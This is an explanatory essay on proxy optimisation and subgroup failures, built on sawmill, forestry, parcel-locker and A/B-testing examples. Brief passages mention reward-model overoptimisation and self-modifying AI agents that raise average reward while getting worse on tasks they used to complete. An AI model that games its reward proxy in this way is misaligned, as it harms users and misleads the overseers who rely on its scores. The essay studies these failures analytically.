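# When optimising a proxy works overall but fails for some cases

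## How a good overall result can hide a bad one

When a goal is slow or hard to measure, people and computer programs often choose between options by a quantity they can measure instead. The goal is called the *true objective*, and the quantity that stands in for it is the *proxy*. For example, a sawmill may want boards that sell for a high price but choose its cuts by the volume of timber they yield. Similarly, a developer who wants a language model to give helpful answers may train it to score well with a *reward model*, a second model trained on human or AI preferences to grade outputs.

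The *proxy-optimal plan* is the available plan that scores highest on the proxy. The *regret* is the true value lost by following it instead of the plan that does best on the true objective. The *share attained* is the true value of the proxy-optimal plan divided by the highest true value attainable. Because this share pools all the cases, it can be as high as 98 per cent even when one kind of case does badly.

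Such a set of cases is a *subgroup* if we can identify it by some feature other than the loss itself, such as a log's diameter or a speaker's dialect. Without this condition, we could group any failures together after the event and call them a subgroup, but we would learn only that they failed.

### One hundred logs

Suppose a mill has 95 small logs and 5 large ones, and can saw each in pattern A or pattern B. (The figures are invented.) On a small log, A yields 0.10 cubic metres of boards worth 10, and B yields 0.09 cubic metres worth 9. On a large log, A yields 0.50 cubic metres worth 20, and B yields 0.48 cubic metres worth 25, perhaps because B leaves the widest boards whole.

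A mill that cuts for volume uses A on every log and earns 95 × 10 + 5 × 20 = 1,050. The best plan uses A on the small logs and B on the large ones and earns 950 + 125 = 1,075, so the regret is 25.

| Logs | Value when cut for volume | Highest attainable value | Share attained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 small | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| 5 large | 100 | 125 | 80% |
| All 100 | 1,050 | 1,075 | 97.7% |

The pattern that gives the most volume differs from the one that gives the most value on 5 logs out of 100, so the *disagreement rate* is 5 per cent. The *worst-group loss* is found by dividing each examined subgroup's regret by what that subgroup could yield and taking the largest result, which here is 20 per cent. The next section gives the formulas.

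The mill could not have found the problem by checking the correlation between volume and value, which is 0.97 across the 200 combinations of log and pattern. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the difference between large and small logs, but the mill only chooses between two patterns for the same log. On the large logs, the pattern with more volume has less value. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a positive correlation in some reference population does not establish that the plan with the best proxy score is also the best plan on the target.

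This problem is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses once the data are split into groups. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for judging proxy metrics in online experiments, tests for this reversal by checking whether the proxy and the real outcome move in the same direction within each segment of users.

### What produces the pattern

Volume ranks the two patterns correctly on 95 of the logs, so the mill loses nothing there. The large logs, where volume ranks them wrongly, hold only 125 of the attainable 1,075, or 11.6 per cent. The mill loses a fifth of that, so its overall shortfall is 2.3 per cent. With 50 small logs and 50 large ones, the same rule would earn 1,500 of a possible 1,750, or 85.7 per cent, even though the large logs would still yield 80 per cent of their potential. The share attained on one population is therefore weak evidence about another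 with a different mix.

The proxy also changes little between some options that differ greatly in true value. Switching a large log from A to B lowers the volume by 4 per cent but raises the value by 25 per cent. When two options almost tie on the proxy, a small discrepancy between what the proxy counts and what buyers pay for is enough to reverse the choice. Across the whole yard, the best plan eliminates the regret by giving up 0.1 of 12.0 cubic metres, less than 1 per cent.

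Sienicki and Sienicki prove a simple bound that shows how accurate a proxy must be to rule this out. Suppose the proxy and the true objective are on a common scale and never differ by more than ε on any available plan. The best plan's true value is then at most its proxy score plus ε. The proxy-optimal plan's proxy score is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is at most ε below that score. So the regret, which is the true value lost by choosing the proxy-optimal plan instead of the best one, cannot exceed 2ε.

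The bound requires the error to be small on every option, which a small average error does not guarantee. Suppose the mill estimates value from volume, at 100 per cubic metre for small logs and 50 for large ones. Its estimates for small logs are exact. For a large log, it estimates 25 for A, which is worth 20, and 24 for B, which is worth 25. The average error over all 200 combinations is only 0.15, but how much the mill can lose on a log depends on the largest error, which is 5.

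The direction of the error matters too. According to *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option isn't underestimated, whereas a single large overestimate can cause significant regret. In the log example, once the estimate for A is corrected to 20, the mill picks B even though B is still underpriced at 24.

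A medical imaging model can perform well on average but much worse on an important subgroup. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC, roughly the chance that it rates a random image with the condition above a random image without it, was 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, which treats the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one. Drains appeared in 80 per cent of the pneumothorax images in the test set, so the easier cases dominated the overall score. Those cases were also less urgent, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

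No one in that study used a proxy to choose a plan, so it is relevant to averaging but not to regret. The subgroup was also harder to identify than in the log example, because a mill can measure a log's diameter but the X-ray data had no label for drains. A radiologist noticed the subgroup while looking through the cases the model had missed, and the researchers then had the test images labelled to confirm it.

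### Failures that take a different form

A proxy can fail in every subgroup, in which case the overall result is enough to find the fault. If pattern B on a small log were worth 12.5 instead of 9 in the example, cutting for volume would still earn 1,050, but the best plan would earn 1,312.5. The mill would then get 80 per cent of the best possible earnings on small logs, on large logs and in total.

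Other proxies work well until they are optimised too strongly. *Optimisation pressure* is how far a decision process goes to raise the proxy, and *overoptimisation* is the stage at which the true reward falls as the proxy score rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small numerical model. One proxy in the model overrates poor outputs that are initially rare. As optimisation pressure increased, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to about 0.40. With a second proxy, which overrates an output that is already common, the true reward fell from the start.

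The log example has no such turning point. Suppose the mill follows volume on some fraction of its logs and picks a pattern at random for the rest, so that the fraction measures the optimisation pressure. As it rises from zero to one, the expected total climbs steadily from 1,015 to 1,050, while the large logs' contribution falls steadily from 112.5 to 100. Someone watching only the total would not see that optimisation hurts the large logs from the start.

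The formal work on stronger optimisation is of limited use for judging subgroups, because its results are about averages. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model optimisation as keeping only the cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. In the outcome they call benign, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining cases goes to zero, but the expected goal still rises to its maximum. In the strong outcome, the expected goal falls to its minimum. They derive the benign outcome for a goal and a discrepancy that are jointly Gaussian, with the goal varying more than the discrepancy, and the strong outcome for an example whose discrepancy is heavy-tailed (prone to occasional extreme values). Both results describe the average over all cases above the threshold, so at any given threshold a small subgroup can do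 badly while the average stays high.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know beforehand how far a proxy can be optimised before it fails, so they want a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. But a limit set by watching the total would not have protected the large logs.

Suppose instead that the errors are random. The mill knows the right pattern for every log, but a faulty scanner sends 25 randomly chosen small logs to pattern B. The mill loses 1 on each and earns 1,050, the same as when it cut for volume. But no group of logs, however chosen, loses more than 10 per cent, and sorting the logs by diameter or species would not reveal the cause.

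*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines decisions based on estimates with errors of this kind. In one of its examples, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect a disappointment of 0.85, the amount by which the result falls short of the forecast. The regret is zero, because no option was better than the one chosen. A plan can therefore fall far short of its forecast and still be as good as any alternative.

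### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi credit the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its spread to Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's comment on audit in British universities.

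*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms and defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The 100 logs don't quite fit that definition, because volume was already a poor proxy for value on large logs before anyone cut for volume, so optimisation didn't cause a collapse. The four mechanisms are still the best available list of ways a proxy can fail, and each can produce a failure confined to a subgroup, though under different conditions.

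*Regressional* Goodhart is selection for noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the highest proxy scores will tend to have both a high true value and a lucky error, so their true value falls short of their score. If everyone's scores are equally noisy, this shortfall isn't tied to any other feature of the cases, but the noise may be unequal. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a selector who sees unbiased estimates of candidates' quality and does not know that they are noisier for one group than for the other. If true quality is normal with variance 1 in both groups, and the error variance is 1 in the noisier group and 0.25 in the other, a candidate who scores 2 above the mean is, on average, truly 1.0 above it in the noisier group and 1.6 above it in the other. A selector who takes scores at face value will therefore go wrong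 mostly in the noisier group, even though the scores are unbiased.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal does not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds. In model insufficiency, someone has fitted too simple a relationship to the ordinary cases. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs between regions. The large logs most closely match a change of regime, with log size as the boundary, but they don't fit Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model if its terms are constants. In that model, the goal equals the proxy plus one term below the boundary and the proxy plus another term above it. Adding the same constant to two options doesn't change their order, so the proxy would still correctly rank any two options on the same side. For the proxy to misrank the large logs, the relationship has to reverse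 beyond the boundary, so that more volume means less value.

In *causal* Goodhart, the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. Building many windmills in one area slows the wind there, so the model becomes wrong for that area. The failure is local because the intervention was. Similarly, if a teacher altered the test scores of a single class, the scores would be worthless as a measure of learning in that class but still informative elsewhere.

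*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when other people know about the proxy and respond to it in pursuit of their own aims. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models a selector who publishes one admission rule for two groups. Candidates may then pay to improve their measured features, as families pay for coaching before the SAT, the American college admission test. Improving the features costs one group less and does nothing for true quality. A cut-off high enough to exclude every unqualified candidate in the group with lower costs also excludes some qualified candidates in the other group. Even a selector who knows both groups' costs ends up admitting some unqualified members of the advantaged group and rejecting some qualified members of the other.

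*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves a related result about the cost a qualified person must bear to be recognised as qualified. As the institution makes its rule more accurate, the gap in that cost between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens. Both results are theorems about models, and neither work measured a real admissions system. They show that the same change of rule can improve overall accuracy and leave one group worse off.

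## How the divergence is measured

The four measures introduced with the 100 logs use only two numbers for each option, its true value V and its proxy score P. For each case, let b (best) be the option with the highest V and c (chosen) the option with the highest P. The regret on that case is V(b) − V(c).

| Measure | Formula | 100 logs cut for volume |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | total V(b) − total V(c) | 1,075 − 1,050 = 25 |
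| Share attained | total V(c) ÷ total V(b) | 1,050 ÷ 1,075 = 97.7% |
| Disagreement rate | cases where c differs from b ÷ all cases | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% |
| Worst-group loss | the largest, over the groups examined, of a group's regret ÷ its total V(b) | 25 ÷ 125 = 20% |

Regret is never negative, because b is at least as good as every other option. It is zero exactly when the chosen option is as good as b, so a choice between two options of equal value shouldn't count as a disagreement. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods that train predictive models for the quality of the resulting decisions, uses the same definition but for costs, which reverses the order of the subtraction.

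The share attained depends on where the scale of value starts. Suppose the mill paid 900 for its logs and counts profit instead of sales. Cutting for volume then earns 150 and the best plan earns 175, so the share attained drops from 97.7 to 85.7 per cent, although the regret is still 25. Reward model scores often have no natural zero. A percentage of the maximum score then means little, and the regret is a safer measure.

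### From the total to a subgroup

Let L be the overall relative loss, which is the total regret R divided by the total attainable value T, or one minus the share attained. Now split the cases into groups that don't overlap and that together include every case. The total regret is the sum of the groups' regrets. Dividing by T, and then multiplying and dividing each term by that group's own attainable value, gives

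R/T = (T₁/T)(R₁/T₁) + (T₂/T)(R₂/T₂) + …

In each term, the first factor is the group's share of attainable value, w, and the second is the group's own relative loss. So the overall loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

For the logs, this is 0.884 × 0 + 0.116 × 0.20 = 0.023.

If the mill decides each log separately, no group can have a negative regret, so no group's term w₁L₁ can exceed the total L. A group's loss L₁ is therefore at most L/w₁, the overall loss divided by the group's share of attainable value. For the large logs this limit is 2.33 ÷ 11.63, or 20 per cent. They lose the full 20 per cent because the small logs lose nothing.

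When the plan attains 98 per cent overall, and no option has a negative value, the limits are as follows.

| Group's share of attainable value | Most the group can lose |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% or less | 100% |

A result of 98 per cent rules out a serious loss for any group that holds half the value, but a group that holds 2 per cent of the value could still lose all of it. Such a group could contain half the cases, because the number of cases in a group can be a poor guide to its share of the value.

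### When cases compete for a budget

The bound fails when the cases compete for a limited resource, because what a plan takes from one group goes to another. Suppose a different mill has 50 oak logs, worth 11 each once sawn, and 90 pine logs, worth 10 each, but has time to saw only 100 logs. The best plan is to saw all the oak and 50 of the pine, which earns 550 + 500 = 1,050. If each pine log yields more volume than each oak log and the mill picks logs by volume, it saws all the pine and only 10 of the oak, which earns 900 + 110 = 1,010.

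The overall loss is 3.8 per cent. The oak's contribution falls from 550 to 110, a loss of 80 per cent, whereas the bound would have limited the loss to 7.3 per cent. The identity still holds if we measure each group's loss relative to its contribution under the best overall plan. But the pine has a relative loss of minus 80 per cent, which is a gain, so the two terms nearly cancel. A bound on one group's loss must include the other groups' gains as well as the overall regret. Here that gives 40 + 400 = 440, which equals the oak's loss.

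When a proxy works overall but fails for some cases, the failures matter if the cases are people, as when a health system has a fixed number of places to offer its patients. A company that mills only its own logs has no reason to care about such failures.

Gains and losses can also cancel when a system is compared with an earlier version of itself instead of the best available plan. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. It splits the change in average reward into contributions from tasks the old version failed and tasks it completed. Suppose the old version fails 20 per cent of its tasks. If the new one scores 0.30 higher on those and 0.05 lower on the rest, the average rises by 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02, even though the agent has become worse at the kind of task it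 used to complete.

Cai and colleagues measure the average absolute change on previously successful tasks, so that gains on some can't offset losses on others. Their basic rule accepts a new version only if its gain on failed tasks exceeds the largest loss that this measure allows on the previously successful ones, with a margin for estimation error. Under their assumptions, average performance across all tasks then improves with high probability, though a small group of tasks can still get worse.

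Budgets can also make a plan based on faulty estimates impossible to carry out, for instance because it needs more saw time than the mill has. Such a plan has no true value to compare. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) fixes a rule in advance for correcting the planned selection so that it can be carried out. The regret is the difference in true value between the corrected selection and the best feasible one.

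### How accurate the proxy has to be

The 2ε bound from the previous section also applies case by case, and splitting the regret on a case into three differences gives a tighter limit:

V(b) − V(c) = [V(b) − P(b)] + [P(b) − P(c)] + [P(c) − V(c)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative because c has the highest proxy score. So the regret is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best option plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Neither amount can exceed ε, the largest error on any option. When the mill estimated value from volume, it underrated pattern B on a large log by 1 and overrated pattern A by 5. The sum of these errors limits the regret to 6, while 2ε gives a limit of 10. The actual regret was 5. An error that is the same for every option in a case does no harm, so a mill that overprices both patterns for a log by 50 still picks the right one.

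A small average error gives much less protection. If a case has n options with an average absolute error of m, the errors add up to nm, and all of that could fall on the best option and the chosen one. The regret can therefore be as large as nm, which is 10 for 1,000 options and an average error of 0.01. This could happen if the best option is worth 10 and the proxy rates a worthless option just above it, even if every other estimate is exact. Picking the option with the highest score reliably selects an option overrated in this way.

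Large prediction errors can also be harmless. Mandi and colleagues give the example of a knapsack with room for one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. Suppose a model predicts 0 and 6. It is wrong by 2.5 and 3, but it picks the better item, so the regret is zero. A model that predicts 2.8 and 2.7 is wrong by only 0.3 on each, but it picks the worse item, so the regret is 0.5. Perfect predictions always give perfect decisions, but Mandi and colleagues note that beyond a certain point, reducing the prediction error may not improve the decisions and can make them worse.

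*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) uses this fact in training. Its method starts with the ordinary squared-error gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the model to predict more accurately. It then removes the components of the error that don't affect the decision, which leaves the gradient of the regret.

### Frequent disagreement with little loss

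The disagreement rate can be high while the loss is small, because a disagreement between two nearly equal options adds almost nothing to the loss. Suárez, Deza and Raviv (2026) give an example in *Admission and Assortment Optimization for Multi-size Automated Parcel Lockers*, which models banks of lockers where customers collect parcels. A small parcel can go into a large locker, but it may then block a large parcel that arrives later, and turning away a large parcel incurs a bigger penalty. The simplest policy is to accept every parcel that fits. This amounts to using the penalties avoided today as a proxy for the long-run average penalty.

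Suárez and colleagues computed the optimal policy for 270 systems with three or four sizes of locker. Always accepting was suboptimal in 49 of them, or 18 per cent. In those 49 systems, the extra cost had a mean of 0.0171 per cent, a median of 0.0052 per cent and a maximum of 0.1004 per cent.

In all 49 systems, parcels stayed in the lockers for a long time. Always accepting was the best policy in all 90 systems where each parcel had a one-in-two chance of being collected in each delivery cycle, but in only 48 of 90 where the chance was one in four. A small parcel in a large locker does harm only if it is still there when a large parcel arrives and finds no room, so the proxy goes wrong only when this is fairly likely. Even then, the two policies cost nearly the same. The gap was somewhat larger, at up to 0.1663 per cent, in a separate test on banks of nine lockers, and it shrank to 0.0014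 per cent when the banks were five times the size.

The mill's decisions differed from the best plan on only 5 per cent of its logs, but it lost 2.3 per cent of the attainable value, more than twenty times the largest gap among the 270 systems. The comparison is rough because the mill's loss is a percentage of value and the systems' gap is a percentage of cost, and because the 18 per cent counts whole systems instead of single decisions. It still shows that a disagreement rate can't be used as a measure of loss.

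Although the overall gap is tiny, the two policies may not serve owners of large parcels equally well. Always accepting could turn away more large parcels and fewer small ones while hardly changing the total penalty. The bound on a group's loss doesn't apply here because parcels of different sizes compete for the same lockers.

### Inoptimality loss in forestry

Forest planners call regret *inoptimality loss*. A planner starts with inventory data on each stand of trees, simulates several schedules of thinning and felling, and picks the one with the highest net present value (future income minus costs, discounted to today). If the data contain errors, the planner may pick the wrong schedule. To find the loss, researchers use the correct data to simulate both the schedule chosen from faulty data and the one chosen from correct data, then subtract the first net present value from the second.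 The net present value computed from faulty data is the proxy, and the value computed from correct data is the true objective.

Ruotsalainen (2021), in *Economic losses in forest management due to errors in inventory data*, measured such losses on sample plots in central Finland. In one study he introduced errors of up to 20 per cent in either direction into the trees' mean diameter and basal area (the combined cross-sectional area of the trunks per hectare). When the faulty data guided ten years of decisions, the losses ranged from 0.11 to 3.01 per cent. Errors in diameter cost more than errors of the same relative size in basal area, mainly because they could change the type of cutting from thinning to final felling or the other way round. Losses were smaller in stands with a mean diameter above about 25 centimetres, because faulty and correct data often led to the same choice there, usually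 final felling.

Losses were also concentrated in a second study, which used errors from an airborne laser and camera inventory. Only about 12.5 per cent of the test plots had any loss. The average loss over all plots was €41 to €81 per hectare, depending on how many field plots the inventory used, so the average on the plots with a loss was about eight times as high.

In a third study, Ruotsalainen added payments for stored carbon to the objective. As the carbon price rose, the same errors caused smaller relative losses, because leaving the trees standing became the best choice on most plots regardless of the data. The loss from using a proxy therefore depends on the objective and the available options as well as on the proxy's accuracy.

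As a benchmark, Ruotsalainen gave each plot the data of another plot chosen at random and measured the resulting loss. The worst combination of errors caused a loss of 3.01 per cent, which was 66 per cent less than the loss from the shuffled data. This implies that shuffling caused a loss of about 9 per cent, so a planner who knew nothing about the individual stands would have attained about 91 per cent of the best value. Even when a plan attains more than 90 per cent of the best value, the proxy may therefore have contributed little.

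In the same comparison for the 100 logs, a mill that picked patterns at random would expect to earn 1,015, a regret of 60. Cutting for volume has a regret of 25, which is 58 per cent less. On the large logs alone, though, cutting for volume has a regret of 25 and picking at random has an expected regret of 12.5, so the proxy is twice as bad as having no information. The comparison doesn't depend on where the scale of value starts, because adding a constant to every option's value leaves both regrets unchanged.

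### Checking the direction segment by segment

A company that tests a change to its website usually can't wait months to see whether customers stay. Instead, it runs an A/B test, showing the new version to randomly chosen users and the old one to the rest, and launches the change if an early signal such as visits or clicks improves. *PROXIMA* combines three figures from past tests to judge such signals. The first is the correlation, across tests, between the effect on the early signal and the effect on the long-term outcome. The second, *directional accuracy*, is the share of tests in which the two effects have the same sign. The third, the *fragility rate*, is the share of user segments in which the early signal moves against the long-term outcome. The combined score weights the correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, at 0.6, and directional accuracy and one minus the fragility rate at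 0.2 each.

Amudala, who developed the method, applied it to two public datasets. He built simulated A/B tests from them because neither was a collection of real ones. The results for the best-scoring early signals were as follows:

| | Criteo (advertising) | KuaiRec (short videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 13,979,592 observations | 7,176 users |
| Simulated tests | 50 | 30 |
| Segments per test | 12, from anonymised user features | 5, by how active users were |
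| Long-term outcome | Conversion | Total watch time or retention |
| Directional accuracy | 100% | 97% |
| Fragility rate | 13% | 68% |
| Combined score | 0.80 | 0.62 |

On average, launch decisions based on the early signal agreed with those based on the long-term outcome in 98.4 per cent of tests. The evidence that this proxy works overall but fails for many segments is weaker than it looks.

The agreement figure is no better than launching every change would achieve. The long-term outcome improved in all 50 Criteo tests and in 29 of the 30 KuaiRec tests, and the best signals favoured a launch every time. The Criteo tests were also random slices of one advertising trial, so the advertisement had the same underlying effect in each, and the measured effects differed only by chance. The Criteo tests therefore can't show whether the early signal could be used to distinguish a good change from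 a bad one.

The fragility rate compares the early signal in a segment with the long-term outcome for *all* users, although the relevant comparison is with the long-term outcome in that same segment. Suppose a change benefits users overall but drives away the most active ones. A fall in the early signal among the most active users would correctly predict the harm, but the method would count the segment as fragile. It would count the segment as sound if the signal rose, even though the signal would then be misleading. Amudala chose this comparison deliberately, on the grounds that a company asks whether each segment's signal supports the overall launch decision. As a result, the 68 per cent is not the share of segments in which the proxy failed.

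Even a corrected fragility rate would measure disagreement rather than loss, because it counts signs and ignores the size of the effects. The weights in the combined score also favour overall results over results within segments. On Criteo, early watch time had no fragile segments and perfect directional accuracy, but it scored 0.65, below the 0.80 of signals with 13 per cent fragility, because its correlation was lower. Amudala considers a fragility rate below 70 per cent acceptable when directional accuracy stays high, though he advises companies to monitor the fragile segments. A threshold that lenient would accept proxies that do well overall but badly for a subgroup.

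### Statistical traps

Anyone who looks at enough subgroups will find one that seems to do badly. If we run independent tests on 20 groups that have no real problem, each at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Amudala acknowledges that *PROXIMA* makes no correction for this and that a different division into segments could give a different fragility rate. The standard remedy is to search for the subgroup in one part of the data and measure its loss in a separate part.

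An upper limit on a subgroup's average loss can also be calculated without naming the subgroup. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a measure called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss among the worst-off fraction of cases, say the worst 5 per cent. No group of that size can have a higher average loss, whatever feature defines it. For the 100 logs, the worst 5 per cent are the five large logs and the measure is 5 per log, so the limit equals the large logs' actual average loss. In the variant where a faulty scanner missawed 25 random small logs, the measure is 1 per log, although the small logs lost an average of only 0.26 each. The measure can't distinguish a mistreated group from scattered bad luck. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) reduces this problem by averaging the loss expected from each case's features instead of the loss it suffered.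 For a given model of expected loss, the error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

Small groups make the worst-group loss look larger than it is. Suppose the true loss is 5 per cent in each of ten groups, and we estimate each loss with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 8 per cent. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the analyst selecting the worst group instead of the best option. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the gaps between groups are biased upwards in this way, and that the bias is misleading when there are many groups and some are small. Dropping the small groups is a poor solution because it can exclude people who are already marginalised.

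According to *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), the bias affects the average deviation between groups, the largest deviation and the variance. Its size depends on the grouping, so figures from different groupings aren't comparable. A simple correction for the variance is to subtract the average squared standard error of the group estimates and report zero if the result is negative.

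Random error in measuring true value can also make the regret seem too large. Suppose two sawing patterns are both worth exactly 10, but each measurement of value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two measured values averages 10.56, while the measured value of the pattern the proxy picks averages 10. The mill appears to lose 0.56 per log and to pick the wrong pattern half the time, though it has lost nothing. If the standard deviation were 2 for one species of tree, the apparent regret for that species would be 1.13, and the proxy would seem to work badly for it. To reduce this bias, the mill can measure each pattern twice, using one set of measurements to identify the best pattern and the other to estimate its value. The regret estimate then tends to be slightly too low, since the first set sometimes points to the wrong pattern.

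The hardest problem to correct is that the "true" objective is often a proxy itself. Ruotsalainen treated field measurements as free of error, although he used models to predict the heights of most of the trees, and the net present values came from a simulator that has to predict decades of growth. In rare cases, the schedule chosen from faulty data was worth more than the reference schedule, so the reference schedule was sometimes not the best available. He set these negative losses to zero, which slightly raises the average loss. Reward-model experiments have the same problem when a larger reward model provides the gold reward.

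If the stand-in used as the measured "truth" never differs by more than η from what the decision-maker really wants, the real regret can exceed the measured regret by at most 2η, by the same argument as for the proxy. But the stand-in's error may be much larger for one subgroup than for the rest. If the stand-in and the proxy make the same mistake about that subgroup, the measured loss there can be zero while the real loss is large, and more data of the same kind will not reveal it.

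## Timber cut for volume or for value: the effect of size

A computer can list the ways of sawing a log and calculate the volume and sale value of the boards from each. *Performance of softwood plantation sawmills* (Ngobi, Kambugu and colleagues, 2024) made these calculations for pine logs at four sawmills in Uganda. The proxy is *volume recovery*, the volume of boards as a percentage of the log's volume. The true objective is *value recovery*, the sale value of the boards per cubic metre of log. Most sawmills cut for volume, and the study estimates how much sale value they lose by doing so.

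One of the four mills was medium-sized and sawed about 500 logs a day with band saws, whose blades are thin loops of toothed steel. The other three were mobile and sawed 60 to 65 logs a day. Two of these had band saws, and the third had a circular saw, whose thicker blade turns more of the log into sawdust.

### Computing the two plans

The researchers took every 14th log at the medium mill and every second log at the mobile ones. They measured each log's length, bark and diameter at both ends, and recorded the thickness of the saw blade and the mill's price for each size of board.

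They then treated the narrow end of the log, without its bark, as a circle of radius r. All four mills used *cant sawing*, which means cutting a block from the middle of the log, sawing the block into boards and taking further boards from the offcuts. For boards of width w and thickness h, and a saw cut of width s, the number that fit in the block is

n = [2√(r² − (w/2)²) + s] ÷ (h + s), rounded down.

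The square-root term is the height of the tallest block of width w that fits in the circle. Each board uses its own thickness plus one saw cut, except the last, which needs no cut after it. For a log 28 centimetres across and a saw cut of 4 millimetres (an invented figure), the block for boards 200 millimetres wide is 196 millimetres high and yields six boards 25 millimetres thick.

Next, the program added whatever boards would fit in the offcuts at the sides, top and bottom. This gave a list of possible patterns for each log, each with a volume and a value. The pattern with the most volume became the log's volume plan, and the one with the most value became its value plan.

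Finally, the researchers grouped the logs by diameter into three classes, which are the subgroups here, and averaged the results in each class. Nobody sawed the logs to these patterns, and the values depend only on the sizes and prices of the boards, not on knots, which also affect the price.

### Where the loss falls

The table lists value recovery under the volume plan, then under the value plan, in US dollars per cubic metre of log. The percentage is the first figure as a share of the second.

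| Mill | Small logs (10–19 cm) | Medium logs (20–25 cm) | Large logs (over 26 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium band | 65 of 65 (100%) | 76 of 79 (96%) | 93 of 112 (83%) |
| Mobile band A | 36 of 36 (100%) | 41 of 43 (95%) | 54 of 69 (78%) |
| Mobile band B | 35 of 35 (100%) | 41 of 43 (95%) | 54 of 69 (78%) |
| Mobile circular | 28 of 31 (90%) | 35 of 37 (95%) | 37 of 38 (97%) |
| Average of the four | 40 of 42 (95%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 60 of 72 (83%) |

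At the three mills with band saws, cutting for volume does not reduce the value of small logs, but it reduces the value of medium logs by 4 or 5 per cent and of large logs by 17 to 22 per cent. At the circular mill the order is reversed, and large logs lose the least, about 3 per cent. The four-mill average in the bottom row, a loss of a sixth for large logs, therefore greatly overstates the loss at the circular mill.

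Ngobi and colleagues tested whether the two plans differed significantly in value. The size of the loss matters, but the significance test is not very informative. Regret is never negative, so the average loss could be zero only if the two plans tied on every log.

Ngobi and colleagues don't report the disagreement rate, but we can estimate it from the same tests. If only a few logs cause the average loss, each of them must lose a lot, and the losses will vary widely. When no loss is negative, the share of logs with a loss is at least m² ÷ (m² + d²), where m is the mean loss and d is the standard deviation. For large logs at the medium band mill, m is 19.21 and d is 13.13, so at least 68 per cent of them lost value. For small logs at mobile band mill A, m is only 0.47 and d is 1.40. Two logs out of 19 could account for that if each lost about 4.50 and the rest lost nothing.

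### Why large logs lose more at most mills

Ngobi and colleagues offer two explanations. A larger log can be cut in more ways, and buyers pay extra for wide boards.

The higher price of wide boards is enough to make volume a poor guide to value. In Uganda, a board measuring 25 by 200 millimetres sells for more than one measuring 50 by 100 millimetres, although both are 4.2 metres long and have the same volume. The wider board's cross-section has a diagonal of 202 millimetres, so it can't be cut from any log in the small class. By the formula above, with a 4-millimetre saw cut, the central block yields three such boards from a 22-centimetre log and six from a 28-centimetre log. The choice between wide and narrow boards therefore matters more as logs get larger.

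Dividing value recovery by volume recovery gives a rough average price per cubic metre of sawn boards, which shows how much the premium differed between mills:

| Mill | Small logs, value plan | Large logs, volume plan | Large logs, value plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium band | $191 | $186 | $229 |
| Mobile band A | $100 | $113 | $150 |
| Mobile circular | $94 | $86 | $90 |

At the two band mills, boards from large logs sold for much more under the value plan than under the volume plan. At the circular mill the difference was small, and boards from large logs were worth slightly less per cubic metre than boards from small ones. This suggests that the circular mill earned little or no premium for wide boards. Ngobi and colleagues say that local demand, stocks and production costs also affect prices, but they don't publish the price lists, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

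A longer list of patterns makes it more likely that some pattern with slightly less volume is worth much more, but only if boards differ in price per cubic metre. If they all had the same price, the pattern with the most volume would always have the most value. For large logs, the value plan had a volume recovery of 49 per cent instead of 50 at the medium band mill and 46 per cent instead of 48 at the mobile band mills, but it raised the value by 20 and 28 per cent respectively.

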